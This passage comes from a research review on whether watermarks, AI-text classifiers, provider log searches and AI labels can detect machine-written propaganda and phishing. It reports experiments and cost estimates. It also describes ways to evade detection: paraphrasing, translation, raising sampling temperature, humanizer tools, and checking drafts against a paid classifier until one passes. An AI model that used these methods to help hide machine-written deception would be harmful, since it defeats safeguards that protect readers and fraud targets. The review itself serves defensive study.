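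In theory, the operator of a watermark detector can calculate its false positive rate exactly without collecting any human writing, which is not possible with a classifier. In practice, Meta found that no formula was quite exact and set its thresholds using unmarked answers instead. Repetition is one source of error. If a slogan happens to match the key and appears ten times, a naive detector counts the same coincidence ten times, so Meta's detectors count each combination of a token and its preceding words only once.

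### Facts, code and proofreading

Text watermarks work only where several words would fit. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence naming Isaac Newton's most famous book. After "Principia", only "Mathematica" is correct, so the key can't influence the choice. Long passages of names, dates and figures contain many such tokens. OpenAI found "substantially lower" detection on mathematics than on psychology.

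Code has the same problem because a wrong symbol can break a program. Nemecek and colleagues used two models to generate solutions to 364 programming problems. Their detector separated watermarked from unwatermarked code barely better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.55 and 0.57. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark. The samples were also short. Meta did better with longer code, detecting 39% to 59% of 256-token solutions at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

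If Claude corrects only the grammar and punctuation in a person's text, Anthropic says, the watermark can appear only in the corrections, which may be too few to detect. This is a serious gap for fraud, because a scammer with poor English can write a message himself, have a model correct it and send out fluent text with hardly any watermark. But a translation carries the model's full watermark, even when it is an honest translation of a true document, because the model chooses every word.

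Results in English may not hold in other languages. Nemecek and colleagues cite evaluations in which detection and text quality varied across 11 languages. Li told Fan that textGrain's method could work in Chinese, but that OpenAI's English settings would need adjusting. Propaganda in a less widely spoken language could therefore be harder to detect, even when it comes from a model that watermarks its text.

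### Editing, rewriting and translation

OpenAI tested the effect of replacing words with synonyms. According to Fan, detection of 400-token texts fell from 92% to 66% when 10% of the words were changed, and to 17% when 25% were changed.

A fairly small edit lowers detection this much because the key depends on the preceding tokens as well as the current one. If the detector uses the previous three tokens, as in Meta's tests, a token counts as evidence only if it and those three all survive the edit. When an editor changes 10% of tokens at random, about two thirds of the tokens still count (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). At 25%, less than a third do (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32). At 400 tokens, a detection rate of 92% corresponds to an average score of about 3.7 against a threshold of 2.3. Reducing that score in proportion gives detection rates of roughly 55% and 12%, fairly close to what OpenAI measured, though OpenAI's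 scheme may use a different number of preceding tokens.

Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove its watermark completely but that a full rewrite will. A long text is more likely to remain detectable after light editing because it contains more evidence of the watermark. Rewriting by another model is much more destructive, and in Meta's tests it removed almost every watermark, regardless of the scheme used. Nemecek and colleagues report that watermarks do not survive translation either, so an operation that writes in one language and translates with a tool that adds no watermark can remove the mark unintentionally.

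A watermark is also harder to detect when the marked text is part of a longer, mostly unmarked document. In the earlier green-list example, 200 marked tokens gave a score of 3.5. If someone pastes them into an article with 1,800 tokens of human writing, the same 25 extra green tokens give a score of only 1.1. TextSeal deals with this by searching the article for marked sections instead of scoring it as a whole. Sander, Chang and colleagues found that it still detected such sections confidently when the whole document was ten times as long as the marked section. Testing many sections creates more chances for a false match, so the detector needs stronger evidence before it flags any one of them.

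Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee proved that textGrain is harder to detect after editing than Aaronson's scheme, at least in long texts. In their analysis, a text has n tokens, and a share of about n^(−p) keeps the watermark after editing. The model's uncertainty, measured as the chance that it does not pick its most likely token, is about n^(−q). With a fixed number of columns in its table and a fixed entropy budget, textGrain is detectable only if p + q < 1/2. Aaronson's scheme is detectable if 2p + q < 1, which is a weaker requirement whenever q is above zero.

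In a text of 10,000 tokens where the most likely token has a 90% probability, q is 0.25. Ignoring constant factors, which the theory does not determine, a detector for textGrain would need more than about 10% of the tokens to keep their mark, while one for Aaronson's scheme would need only about 3%. But a detector that just adds up scores has the same limit for Aaronson's scheme as for textGrain. Where the model has many plausible tokens to choose from, q is close to zero and the two schemes have almost the same limit. The proof matters most for long, predictable texts that someone has heavily edited, and most deceivers do not use a model to produce texts like that.

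### Whether watermarks make text worse

Any damage to honest users' text would count against watermarks, however well they work. When Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026, it said the method had no practical effect on quality or content. It cited Google's test of SynthID-Text on live Gemini traffic, in which users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not differ significantly between marked and unmarked answers. People who compared answers side by side in a controlled study saw no difference either.

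The Gemini test covered nearly 20 million responses, but Nemecek and colleagues point out that Google ran it, published only aggregate results and used a version of the watermark designed not to change the quality of each answer. User ratings also reflect only what users notice, and few people will mark an answer down for a wrong date they have no reason to doubt.

*Anthropic's 'Watermark' Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026), from the technology blog Daring Fireball, argues that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing, so steering the choice between them changes the writing. This is a fair objection to green lists, which make some words more likely. It is weaker against the scheme Anthropic describes, because a model without a watermark also chooses between synonyms at random, with the same probabilities.

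Nemecek and colleagues tested how a watermark affects the quality of a model's output. They had two models answer 500 questions with and without a watermark, then generated a second set of unmarked answers to see how much the text varies by chance. A language model judge preferred the marked answers 50.1% of the time for one model and 51.5% for the other, counting ties as half, and other measures of quality hardly changed. The marked answers differed from the unmarked ones no more than the two unmarked sets differed from each other. On code, one model did equally well with and without the watermark, but the other produced correct solutions in 60.7% of samples with it and 63.8% without, a small loss but larger than chance would easily explain.

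Companies that tested their own watermarks found no notable loss of quality in prose. Meta collected 6,000 human comparisons in five languages for TextSeal and found no perceptible difference between watermarked and unwatermarked text. OpenAI reported no meaningful loss on benchmarks for its Astra model, and Mistral found no significant difference for Keyrings.

More worryingly, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies* that all six watermarking schemes they tested, including versions of SynthID-Text and Aaronson's, made models' answers less accurate. They gave models a passage containing the answer to a question and compared the answers with and without a watermark. For each scheme, they counted how many correct answers became wrong with the watermark and subtracted the number that went from wrong to correct. Stronger watermarks generally did more harm, and with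 green lists, numbers and dates were affected most.

They offer two explanations. A watermark may directly favour a wrong token, or it may change earlier words in a way that causes the model to make an error later. In their example, the watermark changes "meeting" to "session", and the model then gives the date as May 21 instead of May 12. To isolate the effect of earlier words, they switched the watermark off just before the model wrote a fact. The model still paid less attention to the relevant part of the passage, and its attention fell further when the question came later in the text. Protecting factual tokens and restoring the model's attention cut the extra errors by about 90%, in a test where the watermark remained detectable in 90% of texts at a false positive rate of 1%.

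The result is easy to accept for green lists, which change the model's probabilities, but harder to explain for Aaronson's scheme. A watermark that reproduces the model's probabilities when averaged over keys should also reproduce its average error rate. Ye and colleagues reply that a particular series of choices can still depart from the facts, but this is equally true of unmarked text. A real loss would have to come from something else, such as repeated phrases, for which the key gives the same numbers again, or a version of the scheme that shifts the probabilities. SynthID-Text has such a version, which produces a stronger mark.

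The evidence favours the companies on ordinary prose, but the question is still open for exact facts. Tests of the commercial systems could settle it, but Nemecek and colleagues note that no company has released matched answers from the same model with and without its watermark. Any harm would fall mainly on honest users, because they have no reason to avoid the watermark.

### Forged marks and marks that identify a user

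Researchers have also forged the watermarks of some published schemes, producing text that the provider's detector attributes to a model that did not write it. The European Commission (2026), in an assessment of marking techniques, includes how hard a mark is to learn and forge among its criteria for reliability. Forgery makes a new kind of disinformation possible, in which someone adds a false mark to a genuine but embarrassing letter and then cites the detector's result as proof that a machine wrote it.

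Letting the public check texts creates a related difficulty, because anyone with the full key could imitate the mark. TextSeal2 allows a provider to publish one of its two keys and keep the other secret. The public key gives a weaker test, which in one setting detected 27% of 100-token answers and 67% of 200-token ones. The secret key gives the full test and can reveal tampering with the public signal.

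The watermarks described so far only indicate which provider's model wrote a text. A multi-bit watermark also carries a short message, such as a customer number. *Look It Up* (Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk, 2026) describes one that can distinguish almost 17 million users with 24 bits. It converts each customer number into a 127-bit string and writes one bit into each token by favouring one half of the vocabulary for a 0 and the other half for a 1. To read the number, the detector recovers the string and finds the closest match in a secret list. Any two strings on the list differ in at least 35 places, so the detector still finds the right one when up to 17 bits are wrong.

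Janas and colleagues recovered 16- to 24-bit numbers almost perfectly from 200-token texts. Recovery was less accurate for very short texts from some models trained to follow instructions, and heavy rewriting or added words remained a problem. Earlier schemes recovered a 24-bit message from 30% to 99.6% of texts, but the two most accurate were very slow. One of them took about eight hours to read a 32-bit message from a single short text.

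A watermark that carried a customer number could help investigators far more than one that gave only a yes-or-no answer, because they could connect the accounts in an influence operation even when no two posts shared any wording. But it would also put everyone else who uses the service under surveillance, including dissidents and whistleblowers. Anthropic says that its watermark contains no information about users. Nemecek and colleagues accept that the published method contains none, but they point out that a provider could give each customer a separate key and find the author by checking which key fits. Nobody outside the company could tell whether it was using separate keys.

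Separate keys would also require more text for detection. A provider that tries a million keys on one document has a million chances of a false match. To keep the overall false positive rate at 1%, it would need a rate of one in 100 million for each key, which means a score threshold of about 5.6. In the green-list example above, half of texts would reach that threshold at about 500 tokens, compared with fewer than 90 tokens for a single key at the same overall rate.

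### A post, an email and an article

OpenAI's figures allow rough estimates for three common kinds of deceptive text. The estimates below assume that the average score grows with the square root of the text's length, and that substituting synonyms reduces it by the same proportion as in OpenAI's 400-token test. All are for a false positive rate of 1%, and only the 80% figure was measured.

| Text | Tokens | Unedited | 10% of words replaced | 25% of words replaced |
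|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media post | 40 | 18% | 10% | 4% |
| Phishing email | 200 | 80% | 50% | 12% |
| Fake news article | 800 | Over 99% | 94% | 35% |

A single post is too short for reliable detection. If a platform checked a million posts and 2% came from a watermarked model, close to the share that Macko and colleagues flagged on X before the 2024 election, the detector would correctly flag about 3,600 posts and wrongly flag 9,800 at a 1% false positive rate. At a 0.1% rate, it would correctly flag about 950 and wrongly flag 980. Pooling an account's posts helps, as it does with classifiers. Ten unedited posts from the same provider's model contain as much text as a 400-token passage, and OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of watermarked passages of that length.

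An email of about 150 words is long enough to test, but the 80% figure is probably optimistic because OpenAI measured it on psychology text, which allows more choice of words than a password reset notice. SynthID-Text reached only 39% at this length in the independent test. Attackers who use a model only to correct their own drafts would leave even less of a watermark to detect.

Watermarks work best on full articles, which remain detectable after light editing. If their model had watermarked its text, the operators of DC Weekly would have been easy to catch, because they left fragments of their instructions to the model in published articles and were clearly not rewriting a quarter of the words.

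## Tests of classifiers that look for machine-written text

Unlike a watermark detector, an AI-text classifier can recognise text from models that apply no watermark. But it relies only on the writing itself, so its errors are much harder to predict.

### How classifiers recognise machine writing

Many classifiers learn from examples. Developers collect texts by people, have language models write counterparts, and train a program to give the machine-written texts higher scores. The program is often a small language model already trained on ordinary text. Pangram's classifier, which several of the prevalence studies used, is trained this way in repeated rounds. According to Russell and colleagues, its developers look for the examples that are hardest for it to classify and add synthetic text to its training data.

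Other classifiers need no such examples, because they measure how predictable a text is. A language model reads the text and assigns a probability, p, to each of its T tokens, given the tokens before it. The usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T)/T)

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. If the model gave every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. Models favour likely tokens, so their writing tends to have a lower perplexity than a person's. But an unusual subject raises perplexity whether a person or a model wrote the text. Binoculars, a free classifier, corrects for this by dividing the logarithm of the text's perplexity by a measure of how badly two similar models predict each other's token choices at the same points in the text. An unusual subject raises both numbers, so the ratio changes less.

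### Short news posts

Da Silva Gameiro, Kucharavy and Dolamic (2024), in *LLM Detectors Still Fall Short of Real World*, tested classifiers on the kind of post that might start a false story on social media. They gave six small open-weight models the first ten words of CNN articles and had them write the rest. They cut the human and machine versions to 500 characters, or about 80 words, and set each classifier to flag roughly 5% of the human ones.

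The table shows the results for Zephyr, the model whose text was hardest to recognise. The last two columns give the share of human articles that each classifier wrongly flagged.

| Classifier | Normal settings | Higher temperature | Repetition penalty | Paraphrased | Human, CNN | Human, BBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on three models' text | 95% | 88% | 85% | 94% | 6% | 40% |
| Trained on one model's text | 93% | 77% | 59% | 71% | 4% | 32% |
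| Fast-DetectGPT (predictability) | 86% | 54% | 24% | 45% | 5% | 5% |
| GPTZero (commercial) | 88% | 54% | 89% | 90% | 7% | 10% |

Temperature is a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. If two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10%, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.2 changes them to about 86% and 14%. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can raise the temperature this much by editing one number, and doing so hid nearly half of the posts from GPTZero and Fast-DetectGPT. A repetition penalty, which makes the model less likely to reuse words, hid three quarters of the posts from Fast-DetectGPT.

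The classifier trained on three models withstood all of this well, but it flagged 40% of genuine BBC articles. It had apparently learned what CNN articles look like and tended to flag articles that looked different. Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues concluded that classifiers were not ready for use against disinformation, and suggested looking for coordinated activity between accounts. The models and classifiers they tested are now more than two years old, but the trade-off they found is still a useful warning, because most tests try classifiers on new machine text and few try them on new human text.

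### Impersonated users

In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) tested conversational replies rather than news. They had two open-weight models impersonate 6,326 real Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages. For each user, a model wrote a short description of the person from old conversations. A second model then replied to a thread as that person, in some cases after seeing the five most similar threads the person had taken part in. The replies averaged 136 characters, much shorter than the news posts.

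Classifiers trained on these replies reached an AUROC of about 0.97 on other users from the same collection. The harder test used Twitter accounts whose own messages had revealed them to be bots. On single posts from these accounts, the AUROC fell to 0.72. Methods that need no training scored between 0.54 and 0.59, little better than guessing.

Averaging the scores of all of an account's posts brought the best classifier's AUROC to 0.99, and 20 posts per account were enough for about 0.97. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, then at a 1% false positive rate, an AUROC of 0.72 means catching about 7% of machine-written posts, and 0.99 means catching about 80% of the accounts that post them. On the same assumption, 20 unrelated posts should have given 0.995, so the 20 real posts carried about as much evidence as ten unrelated ones. This fits the proof by Chakraborty and colleagues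 that evidence adds up more slowly when texts are related.

These accounts were probably easy to detect. The data dates from 2023, and Trokhymovych and colleagues point out that bots which reveal themselves are relatively easy to spot. In their collection, replies were harder to recognise when they came from the larger model or were generated with access to the user's old threads. A careful operator could use both to make detection harder. The researchers advise against banning accounts automatically based on such a score.

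### Why commercial classifiers do so much better

The best tests of commercial classifiers found much lower error rates than these. For *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) collected 1,992 passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, résumés and novels, and had four leading models write a counterpart to each. With the threshold in the middle of its scale, Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the machine-written ones, depending on which model wrote them. GPTZero flagged 0.7% of the human passages and missed between 0.3% and 2.9% of the machine-written ones. An old open-source classifier trained on GPT-2's output flagged 95% of the human passages.

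*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports no errors by Pangram or GPTZero on 200 human and 200 machine-written texts, which included Reddit posts and news articles. Samples of that size can't rule out a true error rate of up to about 1.5%, but they rule out failures nearly as frequent as those on BBC articles.

Better classifiers explain part of the difference, and the texts themselves explain much of the rest. The passages in Jabarian and Imas's test averaged from 80 words for product reviews to nearly 1,000 for novels, while the impersonated replies were perhaps 25 words each. Pangram still did well overall on passages under 50 words, wrongly flagging at most 2.5% of human passages in any genre. But it missed short news passages by two of the four models much more often. This weakness matters for detecting propaganda, although the sample was small.

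The models' instructions also differed. Jabarian and Imas asked their models to match the substance of a passage without copying the author's language, whereas Trokhymovych and colleagues asked theirs to imitate one particular person.

Classifiers can also miss text from new models, even if they rarely flag human writing by mistake. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) describes a test in which models rewrote the abstracts of scientific papers. Pangram wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts, but it labelled between 26.5% and 45.2% of the rewritten ones, depending on the field, as fully human. That share varied strongly with the version of the model.

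Simpler classifiers also perform worse on unfamiliar kinds of text. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a classifier that used stylistic features had an AUROC of 0.97 on the question-and-answer collection it was trained on and 0.67 on another collection.

Text that a person writes and a model edits is even harder to classify, partly because people disagree about whether it should be flagged. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) took abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and had a model edit them lightly. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the originals, but Pangram flagged 64% of the edited versions and GPTZero flagged 38%. A teacher might consider these flags false alarms, while a researcher measuring AI use might consider them correct. A fraud filter that relied on these classifiers would flag some honest senders who had asked a chatbot to fix their grammar.

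Many classifiers also have a "mixed" label, which is less trustworthy than their other labels. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested for false positives using essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT's release. Both commercial classifiers almost never labelled these essays as AI, but GPTZero's rate rose tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and accepted less confident results. The two leading classifiers sometimes give different labels even to whole articles. When Russell and colleagues ran GPTZero on 500 newspaper articles that Pangram had labelled machine-written, it labelled 108 of them human.

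| Test | Text | Human text wrongly flagged by Pangram | Machine or edited text caught by Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | Passages in six genres | 0% | 97–99% |
| *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* | Abstracts rewritten by models | 0.02% | 55–74% |
| *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* | Abstracts from 2013–15, lightly edited by a model | 0% | 64% |

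Deceivers can also use "humanizers", programs that reword machine-written text to get it past classifiers. Jabarian and Imas found that one of them, StealthGPT, hardly affected Pangram but made GPTZero miss about half or more of the texts in most genres. Pangram did much worse in the later test on abstracts, where both classifiers missed more than 96% of the humanized texts. The studies used different texts, and probably different humanizers, so Pangram's resistance in 2025 may have been specific to StealthGPT.

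A propagandist or fraudster may not need a humanizer, because they can pay to check drafts with a commercial classifier and discard those it flags. Pangram charged about $0.0016 to check a short passage in 2025. At that price, if the classifier misses 30% of machine-written drafts, finding one that passes takes 3.3 drafts on average and about half a cent in fees. If it misses only 2%, the average rises to 50 drafts and eight cents, still well below the $0.44 that Musser estimated for a post written by hand. These figures apply if each draft has an independent chance of passing and the platform uses the same classifier. A platform could avoid the problem by keeping its classifier private.

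### Who gets wrongly flagged

When a platform acts on a false positive, it may delete a real person's opinion or lock someone out of an account. These errors can fall more heavily on some groups than others. Weixin Liang and colleagues drew attention to this in 2023 with *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. The bias makes sense for methods that treat predictable text as a sign of machine writing, because people writing in a second language tend to use common words and simple constructions, which are easy for a language model to predict.

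The newer results suggest that this problem is smaller in the best commercial classifiers. Pangram flagged only one of 5,000 scientific abstracts, many of which were presumably written by non-native English speakers. Abstracts are heavily edited, though, and a classifier might be more likely to wrongly flag a hurried post by someone still learning English. None of these tests reports separate error rates for non-native writers on social media.

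For social media in general, the best evidence on false positives comes from *A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems* (Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran freely available research classifiers on Reddit and YouTube comments from 2019, almost all of which must be human-written. They used only comments of more than 50 tokens because the classifiers made even more errors on shorter ones.

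RAIDAR has a language model rewrite a text and counts the changes, on the theory that models alter machine-written text less. RAIDAR and another classifier, Ghostbuster, had false positive rates of 1% on their own test data, but they flagged between 9% and 21% of real Reddit comments. Binoculars flagged between 15% and 21% of the comments, and RADAR flagged between 40% and 73%. The rates for 2024 were often barely higher than those for 2019, so these classifiers could not have measured how much machine-written text had appeared in between.

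Dutta and colleagues also audited the classifiers for political bias and conclude that they flag liberal comments slightly more often than conservative ones. The evidence for a general slant is weak. RADAR flagged 62% of comments from a forum for Democrats and only 40% from one for Republicans, but Binoculars flagged the two forums at almost the same rate, and Ghostbuster flagged comments from the Republican forum more often (18% against 13%). On YouTube, the differences between the audiences of MSNBC and Fox News were mostly within the margin of error.

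The results for a forum centred on Black users were just as uneven. RADAR and Binoculars flagged its posts more often than those from the other two forums, while RAIDAR and Ghostbuster flagged them least often. Results were more consistent for YouTube comments about LGBTQ people. Ghostbuster flagged 27% to 30% of these comments and 17% to 21% of comments in general. The researchers selected the comments by subject, so the difference shows that some topics attract more false positives, but not necessarily that some groups of writers do.

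Dutta and colleagues did not test Pangram or GPTZero, which have had far lower false positive rates in other tests. The study's results are a good reason not to base moderation on a free classifier that has done well only on its developers' own data. Retraining RAIDAR on the human comments it had misclassified helped only a little, cutting its false positive rate on Fox News comments from 15% to 9%.

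### Searching a provider's logs

A provider that keeps its model's output can search those logs for a text instead of judging the text's style. Krishna and colleagues argued for this approach in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023). They built DIPPER, a program that rewrites text to escape classifiers, and argued that a search of the logs could still find the original.

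The search works on reworded misinformation because the new wording still has to make the same false claim. A program converts each stored passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same to the suspicious text and looks for the closest match in the log. Synonyms and reordered sentences can destroy a watermark, but they barely change the embedding. If the program handles several languages, the search may even find a text after translation.

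A large technology company could easily afford to store the answers its model writes. If the model wrote a billion answers a day, each about 300 words long, the text would take up roughly 1.8 terabytes a day, or about 660 terabytes a year, and the embeddings might double that. Privacy is a bigger problem, since a year's log would include people's medical questions, legal problems and private letters, which could be stolen or obtained by court order. Anyone who wants a suspicious message checked also has to show it to the provider, and may have to ask several providers in turn.

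Searching a larger log of stored answers also produces more false matches. If a human-written email has a one in a trillion chance of falsely matching any given answer, searching a year of answers gives about a 31% chance of at least one false match. Searching only the last 30 days cuts this to 3%. The provider could instead require a closer match, but would miss more rewritten text.

A short retention period would therefore make the search more accurate as well as less intrusive. It might work for phishing, where a message probably goes out soon after a model writes it, but it would work less well for propaganda investigations, which may begin months after the articles appear. Very short messages are a problem with any retention period, since thousands of users may have asked for much the same two-line reply.

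### Does machine origin improve a fraud filter?

Email filters already check who sent a message, where its links lead and how the sender has behaved before. Barracuda's *The email Turing Test* (2024) suggests that machine authorship could be a valuable additional indicator and says the company was building a classifier to detect it, but gives no measurements, so it doesn't show how much this would improve a filter.

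Phishing filters may need help with machine-written email. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested ten existing filters on human-written and machine-written phishing, and nine did worse on the machine-written kind. The filter that did best on human phishing scored 0.78 on it and 0.53 on machine phishing, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The two kinds of email came from different collections, so authorship may not explain the whole drop. In a more controlled test, programs reworded the same 1,600 phishing messages in three ways. The filters' results changed significantly with the rewording method, although the underlying scams were the same.

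Chen and colleagues also scored emails for persuasion techniques such as friendliness and appeals to authority. Among emails written by people, phishing used these techniques more than honest mail did. Language models added them to both, and for most combinations of techniques the increase was larger in honest mail. A filter that treated a model's polished, friendly style as a warning sign would therefore flag mail from many legitimate businesses.

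An email's requests seem more useful than its tone for detecting phishing. Chen and colleagues compared phishing emails that two leading filters both caught with those that only the first caught. The emails that the second filter missed contained fewer urgent demands, requests to log in and requests for information, but the two groups hardly differed in conversational tone.

*PhishSigma++* (Shang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an email filter that largely ignores wording. It extracts 40 types of item from an email and checks how they relate to each other, on the theory that an attacker can reword a message freely but still needs these relationships for the attack to work. On 29,142 emails, the filter achieved an F1 score of 0.97. F1 combines the share of malicious emails caught with the share of flagged emails that are malicious, and 1 is perfect. When the researchers padded the emails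 with harmless words, the score fell only to 0.96, while that of a traditional filter based on word counts fell to 0.02. The padding did not target this filter, so an attacker who did might do better. The filter achieved these results without establishing who or what had written the emails.

The argument for examining style is strongest when a message lacks other clues, such as suspicious links. In *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails* (2025), Opara, Modesti and Golightly tested Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, and noted that machine-written phishing often contains no suspicious link and relies on psychological manipulation. The same is true of many business email compromise messages, which may contain only a polite request to change bank details. But the test used only 63 phishing emails from a single model, too few to show how a style check would perform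 in a real inbox.

None of these studies measured how much detecting machine-written text improves an email filter. That would require testing the same filter with and without a classifier's score, at the same false positive rate, on mail that includes many legitimate AI-written messages. The improvement could be close to zero, because a filter that analyzes the text may already use the same stylistic features. It might be larger when a sender's habits change, as when a supplier who has always written short, careless emails sends a flawless one about a new bank account. But a filter could detect that change by comparing the message with the supplier's earlier ones, whether or not a machine wrote it.

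The same gap exists for social media. Trokhymovych and colleagues expect that combining their text scores with an account's posting times and connections would improve bot detection, but they leave this to future work. The text scores would help most with accounts that behave like ordinary users and can be identified only by what they write.

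## Experiments on how readers respond to AI labels

Readers cannot see a watermark, and few will run a classifier on what they read. Either tool can protect them directly only if a platform or email service uses its result to show an AI label, a visible notice that a machine made the text. The label then has to change what readers believe or do. Ideally, it would lower belief in false claims without changing belief in true ones or making unlabelled text seem more trustworthy.

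### True and false headlines

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested labels on text. In 2023 they showed 1,976 Americans 16 headlines laid out like Facebook posts, half true and half false. Each headline came in two versions, the original and one ChatGPT had written from the same article. Some participants saw no labels, while others saw "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" on all of ChatGPT's headlines. Half the participants rated how accurate the headlines were, and the other half rated how likely they would be to share them, both on six-point scales.

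The label lowered the perceived accuracy of machine-written headlines by 0.21 points. For comparison, participants who saw no labels rated true headlines 1.32 points higher than false ones. The label's effect was about the same for true and false headlines, so it made people more sceptical without making them better at telling truth from falsehood. Human-written headlines also lost credibility when the researchers mislabelled them as AI-generated.

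Without labels, participants rated ChatGPT's versions 0.23 points more accurate than the originals, so the label did little more than cancel this advantage. A deceiver whose AI-written headline was labelled would have been believed about as much as one who wrote the headline himself.

A second experiment, with about 3,000 people in the US and UK, explored why the label had an effect. Some participants were told that "AI-generated" meant a journalist had written the article and AI had only improved the wording. Others were told that AI had written a first draft from a journalist's sources, or that it had chosen the topic and written the whole article. The label lowered ratings only when participants were told that AI had done everything or were given no explanation. Without an explanation, people seem to assume that an AI label means no human was involved, which is unfair to journalists who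 use AI only to edit their writing.

### Labels and persuasion

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, tested whether a label also changes opinions. Their random sample of 3,861 British adults represents the public better than the volunteer panels in most of these studies. Everyone read an article about universal basic income (a regular payment to every citizen) on a page that looked like BBC News. For half of them, the article ended with an icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence."

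The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, or 4.1% of the range. It also slightly reduced interest in learning more about the policy, but did not measurably change support for it. The result for support is hard to interpret because every participant read an article, which left no comparison group that had read none. If the article did not persuade anyone, there was no effect for the label to reduce.

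Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* by measuring participants' opinions before and after they read a message. They had GPT-4o write short messages on four policy questions, such as whether colleges should pay their athletes, and showed one to each of 1,601 Americans. Some participants read that the message came from "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", others read that it came from a human policy expert, and the rest read nothing about its author.

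Support for the policy rose by 9.4 points out of 100 both with the AI label and with no label. It rose by 10.7 points with the human label, but that difference was not statistically significant. Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, so disbelief does not explain why it had no measurable effect. Given the margin of error, the AI label could have reduced the increase in support by up to 1.7 points, about a fifth of the messages' persuasive effect.

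The conditions favoured the messages, because the researchers had corrected the factual errors and calling the model an "expert" may have reassured readers. In the group without a label, 31% already suspected that AI had written the message, which also narrows the contrast with the labelled group. Crude propaganda with a plain label might lose more of its effect.

Earlier experiments gave mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes one in which people found arguments less persuasive when the researchers attributed them to AI instead of a human, especially a human expert. In another, disclosing AI authorship made little difference when the message suited the reader's personality. The first experiment is less relevant to labelling policy because it compared AI labels with human labels, and human writing would normally carry no label.

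Labels may also have less effect as people get used to AI. Wang and colleagues first gave half their participants a short explanation of generative AI. Their results imply that the label lowered perceived accuracy by roughly 0.08 points with the explanation and 0.24 without it. They ran the survey in mid-2024, when only 7% of the British public used ChatGPT every week.

### Labelling the origin or the falsehood

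Altay and Gilardi also labelled false headlines as false. This lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by 0.56 points, about three times the effect of the AI label.

In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of label for images. Some labels described how the image was made, and others warned that it might deceive. The researchers showed each of 7,579 Americans one social media post with an image that journalists or fact-checkers had found to be AI-generated and misleading.

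The effects are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers vary. In the first of two experiments, an "AI-Generated" label lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 SD, enough to move a typical reader from the middle of the unlabelled group to about the 44th percentile. A "Manipulated" label lowered belief by 0.27 SD and a "False" label by 0.23 SD. The AI label had no clear effect on people's stated willingness to share or like the post, while the other labels reduced both.

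In the second experiment, a label that identified the image as AI-generated and warned that it could mislead lowered belief by 0.34 SD. Each part of the label lowered belief, but neither made the other more effective. Some participants said they had not noticed the label at first, even though each saw only one post, so more people would miss it in a busy feed.

The AI label's effect was closer to that of the "False" label with images than with headlines, probably because people treat photographs as evidence. Readers who learn that a picture of an arrest is AI-generated lose their reason to think the arrest happened, but a sentence about the arrest was never proof, so learning that AI wrote it doesn't have the same effect. Experiments on images are therefore likely to overestimate how well labels work on text.

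Every image in this study was misleading, so any loss of belief counted as a success. A real platform would also label honest AI-generated content, which would lose credibility too. A "False" label avoids this problem when the fact-checkers are right, and it also covers lies written by people. But someone has to check each claim, whereas software can apply AI labels to millions of posts.

### What happens to unlabelled content

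Labels can also affect the posts that don't have them. When fact-check warnings appear on only some posts, readers tend to find the others more credible. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that this "implied truth effect" persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. AI labels have an equivalent, the implied authenticity effect, in which people take a missing label as a sign that content is genuine. This effect matters a great deal for watermarks, because a deceiver can avoid the label by using a model that doesn't watermark its output.

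*Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) reports an experiment with 877 German Instagram users. Each person saw 12 posts, six with real photographs and six with images that AI had generated or altered, and judged whether the events had really happened. In two of the three groups, half of the AI images were labelled either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Labelled images lost about 0.27 SD in perceived authenticity, while unlabelled images gained roughly 0.05 SD.

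A gain that small can still outweigh the benefit if labels are rare. Suppose labels reach a share c of all deceptive posts. The loss of belief in labelled posts equals the gain for unlabelled ones when

0.27c = 0.054(1 − c)

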